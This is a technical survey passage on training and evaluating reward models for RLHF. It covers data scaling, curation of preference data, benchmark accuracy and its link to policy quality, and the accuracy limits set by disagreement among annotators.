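In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether reward models trained on small datasets do badly only because they receive too few updates. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons, instead of one, did not change the quality of the responses that the reward models helped produce. One epoch on four times as much data took the same number of updates and gave substantially better responses.

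These experiments used GPT-3 models, but training for one epoch remains common. Aouad et al. and Ahrabian et al. trained their Bradley-Terry models for a single epoch. Ahrabian et al. also saved the network every 20 updates and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, which guards against overfitting within the epoch.

### Returns to more data and larger networks

Researchers have measured the benefit of more comparisons in two ways. One is to check the reward model's validation accuracy or loss. The other is to use the reward model to select responses or train a policy, then measure the quality of the result. Because human judgments are expensive, experiments of the second kind often replace people with a large existing reward model, which labels the training pairs and later scores the resulting responses.

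| Experiment | Source of labels | Comparisons | Reward model parameters | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | Up to about 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | Accuracy |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model with 6 billion parameters | Up to 90,000 | 3 million to 3 billion | Validation loss and the policy's reward |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model with 70 billion parameters | 600 to 300,000 | 0.6 to 4 billion | The policy's reward |

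In the WebGPT experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4 points, with a noisier trend. On these trends, going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, which is almost eight doublings, would add about 3 points. Collecting a little over three times as many comparisons would add the same amount. Neither trend can continue forever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent and inconsistent labels lower the limit further.

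Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their validation loss was close to 0.69, the same as predicting even odds for every pair, and responses chosen with them were little better than the policy's usual output. Above this threshold, all the reward models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, but this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and the researchers warn that it may be peculiar to their setup.

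They also expected two reward models with the same validation loss to be equally robust when a policy is optimized against them, whether the loss came from a bigger network or more data. Their results support this only weakly.

Aouad and colleagues looked for an exact relationship between the number of comparisons and the policy's reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data, with 300 comparisons for each, and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The smallest run used two prompts and a single update. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average labelling-model score at any value of n. A developer without access to the true reward would not know which n to choose, so these figures describe the best case.

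The peak reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation between runs, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons and 57.1 percent for a straight line. On this curve, each doubling of the data adds slightly less reward than the one before. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much reward as going from 600 to 1,200, but requires 150,000 new comparisons instead of 600.

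A logarithm, which gives the same gain for every doubling of the data, fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent. In statistical tests, the square root fit better for the two larger reward models, but the two curves could not be distinguished for the smallest. Either curve would be adequate for planning how much data to collect within this range.

The researchers derived their curve from a theoretical limit on how much any policy can improve:

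gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

The part of the formula with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. A policy that has learned only from these comparisons can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among the 2M. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of m responses is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The formula also implies that once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the limit, and only more data can.

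This argument assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. The theory accounts for a reward model's ability to generalize to similar responses only crudely, through p. The close fit to the experiments is therefore better evidence for the curve than the derivation is.

Real annotators are inconsistent, so Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels for their two smaller reward models. They drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels. The same curve still explained 94.7 to 96.3 percent of the variation. The abstract's range of 97 to 99 percent covers only the runs without noise. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm now fit slightly better than that curve.

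The reward kept rising even though a third of the labels were wrong, probably because the errors were random. A response that was better according to the labelling model was still more likely to win, so the errors tended to cancel out as comparisons accumulated. Errors that consistently favour the same feature, such as a confident tone, would not cancel out.

### Curating 40 million preference pairs

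Large public datasets are likely to contain systematic errors because language models supplied most of the labels. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 percent of the data contained prompts or responses written by language models. The team then used a small amount of careful human work to decide which labels to keep.

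For each pair in a seed set, a language model noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer and how to judge it. Annotators checked and corrected these notes for part of the set and then chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves. The reward model was tested on these human-checked pairs after being trained on pairs labelled by language models.

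The team then repeated the following steps eight times, accumulating about a million pairs:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, and keep the version that ranks the most human-checked pairs correctly.
2. Find similar pairs in the unchecked pool, concentrating on the reward model's weak points. Each human-checked pair that it misranks brings in eight new pairs. A correctly ranked pair brings in three if the predicted probability was 69 percent, and only one if it was 95 percent.
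3. Show each new pair to several strong language models, along with similar pairs that people have labelled, and combine the models' verdicts.
4. Add the new labels to the data and start again.

The next stage was automated and covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. If not, language models judged the pair again, using the same kind of human-labelled examples. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair only if its original label matched this model's ranking and also matched either the language models' verdict or the best reward model's ranking. The pipeline accepted 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

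To separate the effects of quantity and curation, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Without curation, the average test score rose only from 70.0 to 72.2 over the eight rounds, and adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise it above the seed model's score. With curation, the score rose from 71.0 to 79.0, even though filtering left fewer pairs. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 percent of the total, outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

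Many of the discarded pairs were useful once the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Adding them raised the score after eight rounds from 79.0 to 83.0. This seems to have worked because most of the labels were right. Human judges agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the filters kept and 92 percent of those that the team reversed. When an earlier Skywork reward model did the filtering, they agreed with only 69 and 57 percent.

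These gains depended on the human contribution. When the team filtered the same data using a reward model and language models, without human-labelled examples, the score reached 74.2 after eight rounds. In a separate test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

The improvement also depended on what information and tools the annotators had. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had the language model's notes, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. The 0.4-point rise is too small to count as a gain, because the team used a different subset of data for each method and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points.

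## Validation accuracy: typical values and what they predict

A reward model's accuracy depends as much on the test pairs as on the model. Developers can test on held-out pairs, which have the same kinds of prompts, responses and annotators as the training data. They can also use a benchmark, a public set of pairs that someone else built from other prompts. Accuracy can differ widely between benchmarks. One reward model from 2024 ranked 95 percent of pairs correctly on the best-known benchmark but only 64 percent on a set of votes from the public.

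### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Published accuracies from 2022 and 2023 on held-out human-labeled pairs mostly lie between 63 and 76 percent. Several come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second series of open language models. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, using more than a million comparisons from its own annotators and public datasets that included OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's conversations.

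| Held-out pairs | Reward model | Year | Labels | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Llama 2 helpfulness | 2023 | People | 50% | 75.5% |
| InstructGPT, labelers seen in training | InstructGPT | 2022 | People | 50% | 72.4% |
| InstructGPT, new labelers | InstructGPT | 2022 | People | 50% | 69.6% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | Llama 2 helpfulness | 2023 | People | 50% | 72.0% |
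| Anthropic harmlessness | Llama 2 helpfulness | 2023 | People | 50% | 71.0% |
| Meta safety | Llama 2 safety | 2023 | People | 50% | 64.5% |
| Meta helpfulness | Llama 2 helpfulness | 2023 | People | 50% | 63.2% |

The InstructGPT team tested whether their reward model had merely learned the habits of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on the choices of four groups and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was about 3 points lower for the new labelers. The drop could be larger for people outside the project, because all the labelers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

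Stiennon and colleagues kept the same labelers but tested their reward model on a different kind of text. The model, which had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with the labelers on 66.5 percent of pairs of news article summaries.

Differences of a point or two between validation accuracies may be due to chance. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 72 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points.

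More recent papers concentrate on benchmarks. The closest equivalent to the held-out figures is a benchmark made from Chatbot Arena votes, although these votes are not a held-out part of any model's own training set. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models of Liu and colleagues scored between 65.3 and 79.8 percent on this benchmark in 2025. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from September 2026 with an unusual kind of output layer. This model was trained on about 273,000 preference pairs and scored 63.0 percent on the same benchmark.

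### Clear and close preferences

Meta's annotators also marked on a four-step scale how much better the chosen response was. These ratings make it possible to see which pairs the reward models got wrong.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model, Meta helpfulness pairs | Safety model, Meta safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
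| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The models did little better than chance when annotators saw almost no difference between two responses, so average accuracy depends on how many close pairs a dataset contains. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63 percent, but it would have scored 74 percent on a test set made up of equal numbers of "significantly better" and "better" pairs. A developer could raise a validation score by discarding close pairs, without improving the reward model.

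The reward model's uncertainty also separates easy pairs from hard ones. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* can give one response many scores, whose spread represents different possible judgments. For each pair, the researchers drew 32 scores per response and estimated how often the chosen response outscored the rejected one. An estimate near one half meant that the scores barely distinguished the two responses.

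Wang, He and colleagues then removed the least certain pairs from RMB, a benchmark of real user prompts with labels from language models. On the helpfulness pairs, accuracy rose from 80.8 percent to 88.1 percent after they removed 30 percent of them. These figures imply that the model ranked only about 64 percent of the removed pairs correctly. On the harmlessness pairs, accuracy rose from 74.0 to 78.5 percent, which implies about 63 percent on the removed pairs.

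### How the benchmarks work

RewardBench, released in 2024, covers chat, safety and reasoning. Its prompts and responses come from existing tests of language models, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response.

RM-Bench has similar categories, but its wrong answers are harder to spot. For the chat pairs, GPT-4o wrote a response and the developers inserted errors, sometimes by changing a single word. People checked that the original was correct and the altered version was not. RM-Bench also varies response style. In its easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and lists. In its hard comparisons, the incorrect response has these features.

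JudgeBench contains correct and incorrect responses to difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) uses right and wrong answers to five existing tests, and the other uses human votes from Chatbot Arena.

In most of these benchmarks, a reward model chooses between two responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually gives it four, only one of which is right, so random guessing scores 25 percent. If a reward model ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the right response above all three wrong ones only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Partly for this reason, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

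RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories:

- Factuality: the wrong responses contain factual errors, some of which appeared naturally and some of which a model added on request. Two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate.
- Precise instruction following: only one response obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". A program checks this.
- Mathematics: the researchers checked every example by hand.
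- Safety: the responses differ in whether they properly comply with or refuse a request.
- Focus: the wrong responses answer a slightly different question.
- Ties: a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. The reward model has to score all of them above every wrong answer. It also does better if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the differences among the right ones.

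About 70 percent of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chat assistants. Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid prompts from the tests developers run on finished policies, because shared prompts could make a benchmark look better at predicting policy quality than it is.

The table compares a leading reward model from 2024, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with the highest-scoring Skywork model from 2025. The Skywork model is an experimental 8-billion-parameter version trained on curated pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

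| Benchmark | Kind of label | Chance | INF-ORM, 2024 | Skywork, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Known better answers, some chosen by GPT-4 | 50% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness or compliance | 25%, except ties | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| RM-Bench | Correctness | 50% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | 50% | 70.2% | 83.4% |
| PPE human preference | Individual votes | 50% | 64.2% | 79.8% |

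Liu and colleagues report a higher score than Skywork's only on JudgeBench, where OpenAI's o3-mini reached 86.2 percent when prompted to judge with a high reasoning setting. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, lists no higher scores on any of the four newer benchmarks in the table, but it doesn't cover every recent model, so higher scores may exist.

The Skywork scores come from the team that built the models, but the RewardBench 2 leaderboard independently lists 84.1 percent for the standard version. Accuracy again depended on the base model. With the same curated data, Skywork's Qwen3-8B version scored 70.6 percent on the PPE votes, while its Llama-3.1-8B version scored 77.3 percent.

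A reward model with a high average score can also be weak in some areas. On RewardBench 2, the standard Skywork model scored 98.4 percent on focus but 66.3 percent on precise instructions, where most other leading reward models scored below 50 percent. The precise instructions category has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of almost 8 points.

### Why RewardBench stopped being useful

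By late 2024, the leading reward models had reached about 95 percent on RewardBench, which left little room to measure improvement. The remaining differences were also hard to interpret. HelpSteer3-Preference, a paper by Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, describes accidental clues in the data. In the mathematics pairs, correct answers appeared inside a box command and incorrect ones followed the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could learn to recognize the format without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 had also judged which response was better for some of the difficult chat prompts, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

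Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90 percent, scores on seven newer tests didn't consistently rise. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

Malik and colleagues similarly found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for models the team had trained. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

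A reward model can score much higher than another on RewardBench and still be no better at predicting people's choices. INF-ORM, with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1 percent on RewardBench, while the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion, scored 85.2 percent. On the PPE votes, INF-ORM scored 64.2 percent and the Skywork model scored 65.3 percent.

### Correct answers and individual votes

RewardBench would differ from a test of individual votes even if it had no flaws. In most of its pairs, one response is better for a definite reason, such as a correct calculation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also vote on pairs of good responses that differ mainly in style, and two visitors may vote differently on the same pair. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would still get the minority's votes wrong.

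A reward model can also do well on one task and poorly on the other. In the comparison by Wang, He and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter model QRM-Gemma-2 scored 76.7 percent on RewardBench 2, far above chance, but 52.3 percent on the PPE votes, hardly better than guessing.

Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both benchmarks and found a linear correlation of 0.89 between the scores. The correlation falls to about 0.34 without two very poor models that they had deliberately trained on reversed labels. One of the remaining models scored 41 percent on RewardBench 2 but 62.2 percent on the PPE votes, where models that scored nearly 70 percent on RewardBench 2 did about the same.

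The instructions given to annotators can widen the difference. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on the code comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. It scored 54.8 percent on JudgeBench's coding questions, lower than models trained on other parts of the dataset. JudgeBench counts only whether the code is correct, while the annotators, as instructed, also considered whether it had helpful comments and followed an accepted coding style. The model may therefore have scored low partly because it learned the annotators' broader criteria.

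### Where the responses come from

The models that wrote the responses also affect accuracy. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality category, they compared errors that language models made unprompted with errors that models inserted on request. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect. A benchmark made only from inserted errors would therefore overestimate how well reward models catch ordinary mistakes.

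Reward models also slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models based on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. The same was true of Qwen and of Tulu, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. A benchmark whose correct responses all came from one family could give reward models from that family an advantage, so RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

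Training data also changes which errors a reward model detects. Starting from the same Tulu model, Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o and another on 80,000 comparisons that the Skywork team selected from existing datasets. The first model scored 74.3 percent on factuality and 71.3 percent on focus, while the second scored 62.9 and 93.7 percent. Their average scores differed by only about 3 points.

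### Does higher accuracy give better responses?

Developers use accuracy to choose a reward model because testing each candidate by training a policy takes much more computation. Choosing by accuracy seems to work well for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and had 113 reward models each pick the best response. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test score of its picks was 0.87.

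This figure probably comes from favourable conditions. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to write the 16 responses because stronger models got too many of them right, which left the reward models with less to choose between. The relationship may be weaker for a strong policy.

Accuracy was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, then averaged the policy's results on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The table shows six of the reward models.

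| Reward model's starting point and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, GPT-4o labels | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, GPT-4o labels, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

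The worst reward model, which ranked the right response first far less often than chance, badly damaged the policy. Above a certain level, more accuracy made no visible difference to the policy. Nine reward models that started from Tulu and had suitable training data scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

One of these nine had been trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, and the extra epochs had lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 49.8%. The policy trained with it still did almost as well as the best one. The researchers kept the best version of each policy from its training run, so the results don't show whether some policies later got worse. In other settings, a second epoch helped. Eight of the 18 best models in their comparison of base models and datasets had trained for two epochs, which is evidence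 against a general rule of training for only one.

The most accurate of the 17 reward models selected the best responses in best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy in PPO. It was based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was based on Tulu. Two other reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct also produced weak policies. Two based on Tulu did too, though to a lesser extent. They were trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO.

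Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same model family as the policy. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model itself. They found that using a reward model from a different family was harmful, but they tested this with only one policy and didn't establish the cause.

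### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how much a policy loses when its reward model makes mistakes. Like Gao and colleagues, they used reward models in place of people. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations.

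For every combination, they optimized a policy with the imperfect reward model, measured the policy's improvement according to the standard, and divided this by the improvement from optimizing with the standard directly. For example, if the gain was 3 points with the imperfect model and 4 with the standard, the policy had achieved 75 percent of the possible gain.

More accurate reward models generally produced policies that came closer to the full gain. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The researchers also scored how highly the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked among the others, with 1 meaning it always finished first and 0.5 the score for always finishing second. The score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

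Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if the only problem were random error. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Let d be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the reward model's score. If a policy finds responses that score one point higher under the reward model, their true reward is on average d points higher. The researchers solved the relationship between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a short exact form:

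accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

Under these assumptions, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of an improvement in the score is real. The real share would be half at 75 percent accuracy and about 90 percent at 90 percent accuracy.

The experiments didn't always follow this curve. When the standard was the reward model trained with no reversed labels, even strong optimization against the others caused almost no decline in true reward. When the standard was trained with 15 percent of labels reversed, true reward eventually fell during optimization against nearly all the other reward models. Some pairs of models with similar accuracy behaved differently in the two cases. Their errors can't all have been independent noise, because with independent noise a higher score always means a higher true reward on average.

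Choosing different test pairs can make accuracy a somewhat better predictor. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the result better when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared very good responses with middling ones. PPO changed the policy more, so the reward model had to be right about the better responses that the policy learned to produce. Taking the test responses from the policy did not consistently help, but using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly.

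These results come from reward models that were trained from the same language model and differed mainly in how many labels were reversed. Reward models in practice also differ in their base models and training data, and Malik and colleagues found that these differences matter in PPO. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Both groups still found that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results, and that very inaccurate reward models tend to produce poor policies.

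### When the more accurate model does worse

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best policies in its experiments came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The researchers judged the policies with separate, highly accurate reward models made for each task. They attribute the result to more balanced and stable training with the moderately accurate models.

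The PPO results of Malik and colleagues support only part of this claim. Their best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, but a reward model that scored 68.7 produced a policy less than one point worse. This looks more like a plateau than an advantage for moderate accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with three reward models and tested the policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The original model scored 62.4.

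| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Trained on English and code comparisons | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Earlier Nvidia model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three policies, and two other tests showed the same order. The best reward model did score highest on JudgeBench, but the other two were in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on prompts from its reward model's own training data, so the policies differed in their prompts as well as their reward models. The multilingual reward model may have done worse because its prompts were less like those in the tests.

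*Diffusion Reward Models* reports a case in which more accurate reward models did produce better policies. Wang, He and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with three reward models whose average benchmark scores were 62.3, 64.3 and 66.2. The resulting policies scored 71.5, 73.6 and 74.8, respectively, on MT-Bench, a test of chat responses. The average predicted this order better than some of the individual benchmarks did. On RewardBench 2, the reward model that produced the weakest policy scored highest. With only three reward models in each of these two experiments, either order could be a coincidence.

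### Why the size of the reward gap matters for training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Noam Razin and colleagues, offers an explanation for some of these mismatches. It argues that how well a reward model trains a policy depends on both its accuracy and how much its rewards vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that a policy gives response A with probability p and response B otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's preference for A over B, measured as the logarithm of the odds. Without a penalty, the slope of the average reward with respect to this preference is:

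slope = p × (1 − p) × reward gap

If p is 0.5 and the reward gap is 0.8, the slope is 0.2. If another reward model ranks the responses in the same order but with a gap of 0.08, the slope is 0.02. Both models rank this pair correctly and have the same accuracy, but the policy initially learns ten times more slowly from the second. Best-of-n would pick the same response with either model, which may be one reason accuracy predicts its results better.

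The slope also depends on the policy. When the policy gives response A half the time, p × (1 − p) is 0.25, but when it gives A 99 percent of the time, the product is only about 0.01, and even a large reward gap has little effect. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly. This could have contributed to the poor results that Malik and colleagues found when the reward model and policy came from different families, although they did not test this explanation.

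## How disagreement among annotators limits accuracy

A reward model that always picked the response most people prefer would still get some test pairs wrong, because people shown the same two responses often choose differently. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the TL;DR data. In one, the poster is dating a married man who still lives with his wife, and all 22 annotators chose the same summary. In the other, the poster is planning a road trip across the US and wonders whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the annotators split 11 to 11.

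Most test sets contain only one vote per pair. A good reward model can predict that vote when annotators largely agree, but it can do no better than chance when they are evenly split.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let p be the vote share of one response, meaning the fraction of all annotators in some population who would choose it. If the test label comes from one annotator picked at random, a model that favours this response is right with probability p, and a model that favours the other is right with probability 1 − p. The best strategy is to side with the majority on every pair. The accuracy ceiling is the average result of this strategy:

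accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

If annotators split 90 to 10 on a quarter of the pairs in a test set, 75 to 25 on half of them and evenly on the rest, a reward model can reach at most 72.5 percent accuracy on that test set.

Estimating p for each pair takes many votes from real annotators, but researchers can know it exactly in a simulation. Aouad and colleagues changed 33.6 percent of the labels in their noisy-label experiment, so even a perfect copy of the labelling model would have matched only 66.4 percent of them.

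### Why the agreement rate is not the ceiling

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice, because a model can predict the majority choice every time, while an annotator is sometimes in the minority. The agreement rate is easier to measure than the highest accuracy a model can reach, and people often mistake it for that ceiling because they assume a model cannot predict people better than they predict each other.

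If annotators split 84 to 16 on a pair of responses, two annotators chosen at random will agree 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). They agree when both pick the popular response or both pick the unpopular one. A model that always picks the popular response matches 84 percent of the votes.

The same reasoning gives limits for a whole dataset. Let m be the majority's share on a pair, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Two independent annotators from the same population agree on that pair with probability m² + (1 − m)². The best model's accuracy on the pair is m, which is larger by (2m − 1)(1 − m). This difference is never negative, so the dataset's accuracy ceiling is at least as high as its agreement rate, A.

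For the upper limit, the probability of agreement can also be written as (1 + (2m − 1)²) / 2. Averaged over all pairs, (2m − 1)² therefore equals 2A − 1. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average of 2m − 1 is at most √(2A − 1). Since the ceiling is the average of m, this gives:

A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73 percent is consistent with an accuracy ceiling from 73 to 84 percent. The ceiling is 73 percent if annotators are unanimous on 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent. It is 84 percent if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. Real datasets mix close and clear pairs, so their ceilings should lie in between.

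Reward models have matched human labels more often than annotators agree with each other. Meta's Llama 2 helpfulness model matched 75.5 percent of held-out labels in the TL;DR data, whose labelers agree about 72 percent of the time. The two figures come from different subsets of the data, so the comparison is rough.

A reward model whose accuracy equals the rate at which annotators agree with each other may still have much room to improve. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched 66.5 percent of the labels, while the labelers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. The model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would, but the maximum possible accuracy could be as high as 79 percent.

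### Majority labels

Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting several votes for each test pair and using the majority's choice as the label. If 84 percent of annotators prefer a response, it wins a vote among three of them with this probability:

0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 = 0.93

If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, the ceiling on accuracy rises from 84 percent with one vote per pair to 93 percent with the majority of three votes and 97 percent with the majority of five. If every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, the ceiling stays at 73 percent however many votes are collected, because extra votes don't change the label on a unanimous pair, and the majority on an evenly split pair is still equally likely to favor either response.

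Using majority labels also changes the score to a measure of agreement with the majority rather than with individual annotators. In this example, a model that matches 93 percent of the majority labels still contradicts 16 percent of individual votes.

The effect of extra votes helps show where a dataset lies between the two extremes. For part of the TL;DR data, Stiennon and colleagues combined three labelers' votes, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If labelers and researchers had the same preferences and every pair divided them in the same proportion, agreement would be expected to rise to 78 percent. If every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, it would not rise. The result is much closer to the first case, which suggests that the ceiling for the TL;DR data is nearer to 83 percent than to 72. However, a few points of sampling error would change this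 conclusion, and the researchers may have judged by somewhat different standards from the labelers.

Despite the improvement, the team usually collected only one label for each comparison, because they wanted to label as many comparisons as possible.

### Measured agreement rates

Agreement rates are comparable only if the same kinds of people judged similar pairs. The bounds on the accuracy ceiling hold only if both annotators also come from the same population and judge independently, so the table gives a range only for rows that roughly meet these conditions.

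| Data | Who was compared | Agreement | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, training data | Labelers with each other | 72% | 72–83% |
| TL;DR, summaries from one model | Researchers with each other | 73% | 73–84% |
| TL;DR, summaries from one model | Labelers with researchers | 77% | – |
| News summaries | Labelers with each other | 66.9% | 67–79% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% | 73–84% |
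| InstructGPT | Separate group of labelers | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| RMB, helpfulness | GPT-4 with people | 75.4% | – |
| RMB, harmlessness | GPT-4 with people | 78.0% | – |

In the TL;DR data, labelers seem to agree with the researchers more often than the researchers agree with each other, but the standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which probably raised the agreement rates.

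The difficulty of the pairs had a larger effect on agreement. When two summaries came from the same trained policy, and so tended to be similar, the researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time. When one was the human-written reference and the other came from a model trained only to imitate such summaries, they agreed about 80 percent of the time. An improving policy produces more pairs of the first kind, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach when tested on the policy's own output.

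Agreement rose to about 95 percent on comparisons that the researchers had discussed. Some disagreements presumably ended when one person pointed out a detail that the other had missed. But people also defer to colleagues, and judgments made after a discussion are not independent, so the 95 percent figure is weak evidence of the highest accuracy possible on ordinary labels.

For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score each response and built preference pairs from the scores. To check the labels, three people independently judged 200 pairs drawn from RMB and RewardBench, with no ties allowed. On the harmlessness pairs, the labels matched people's choices 89.1 percent of the time for RewardBench and 78.0 percent for RMB. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench only contrasts refusals with harmful answers, while RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless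 but one is better.

Several reward models score above 75.4 percent on RMB's helpfulness pairs. This is possible because the score measures agreement with GPT-4, which disagreement among people doesn't limit.

An agreement rate computed from the published HelpSteer3-Preference labels would be misleadingly high, because Wang and colleagues had already removed the annotations that disagreed most with the others. Nvidia's previous dataset, HelpSteer2, gives a better idea of how much annotators originally disagreed, because researchers later released all its individual annotations.

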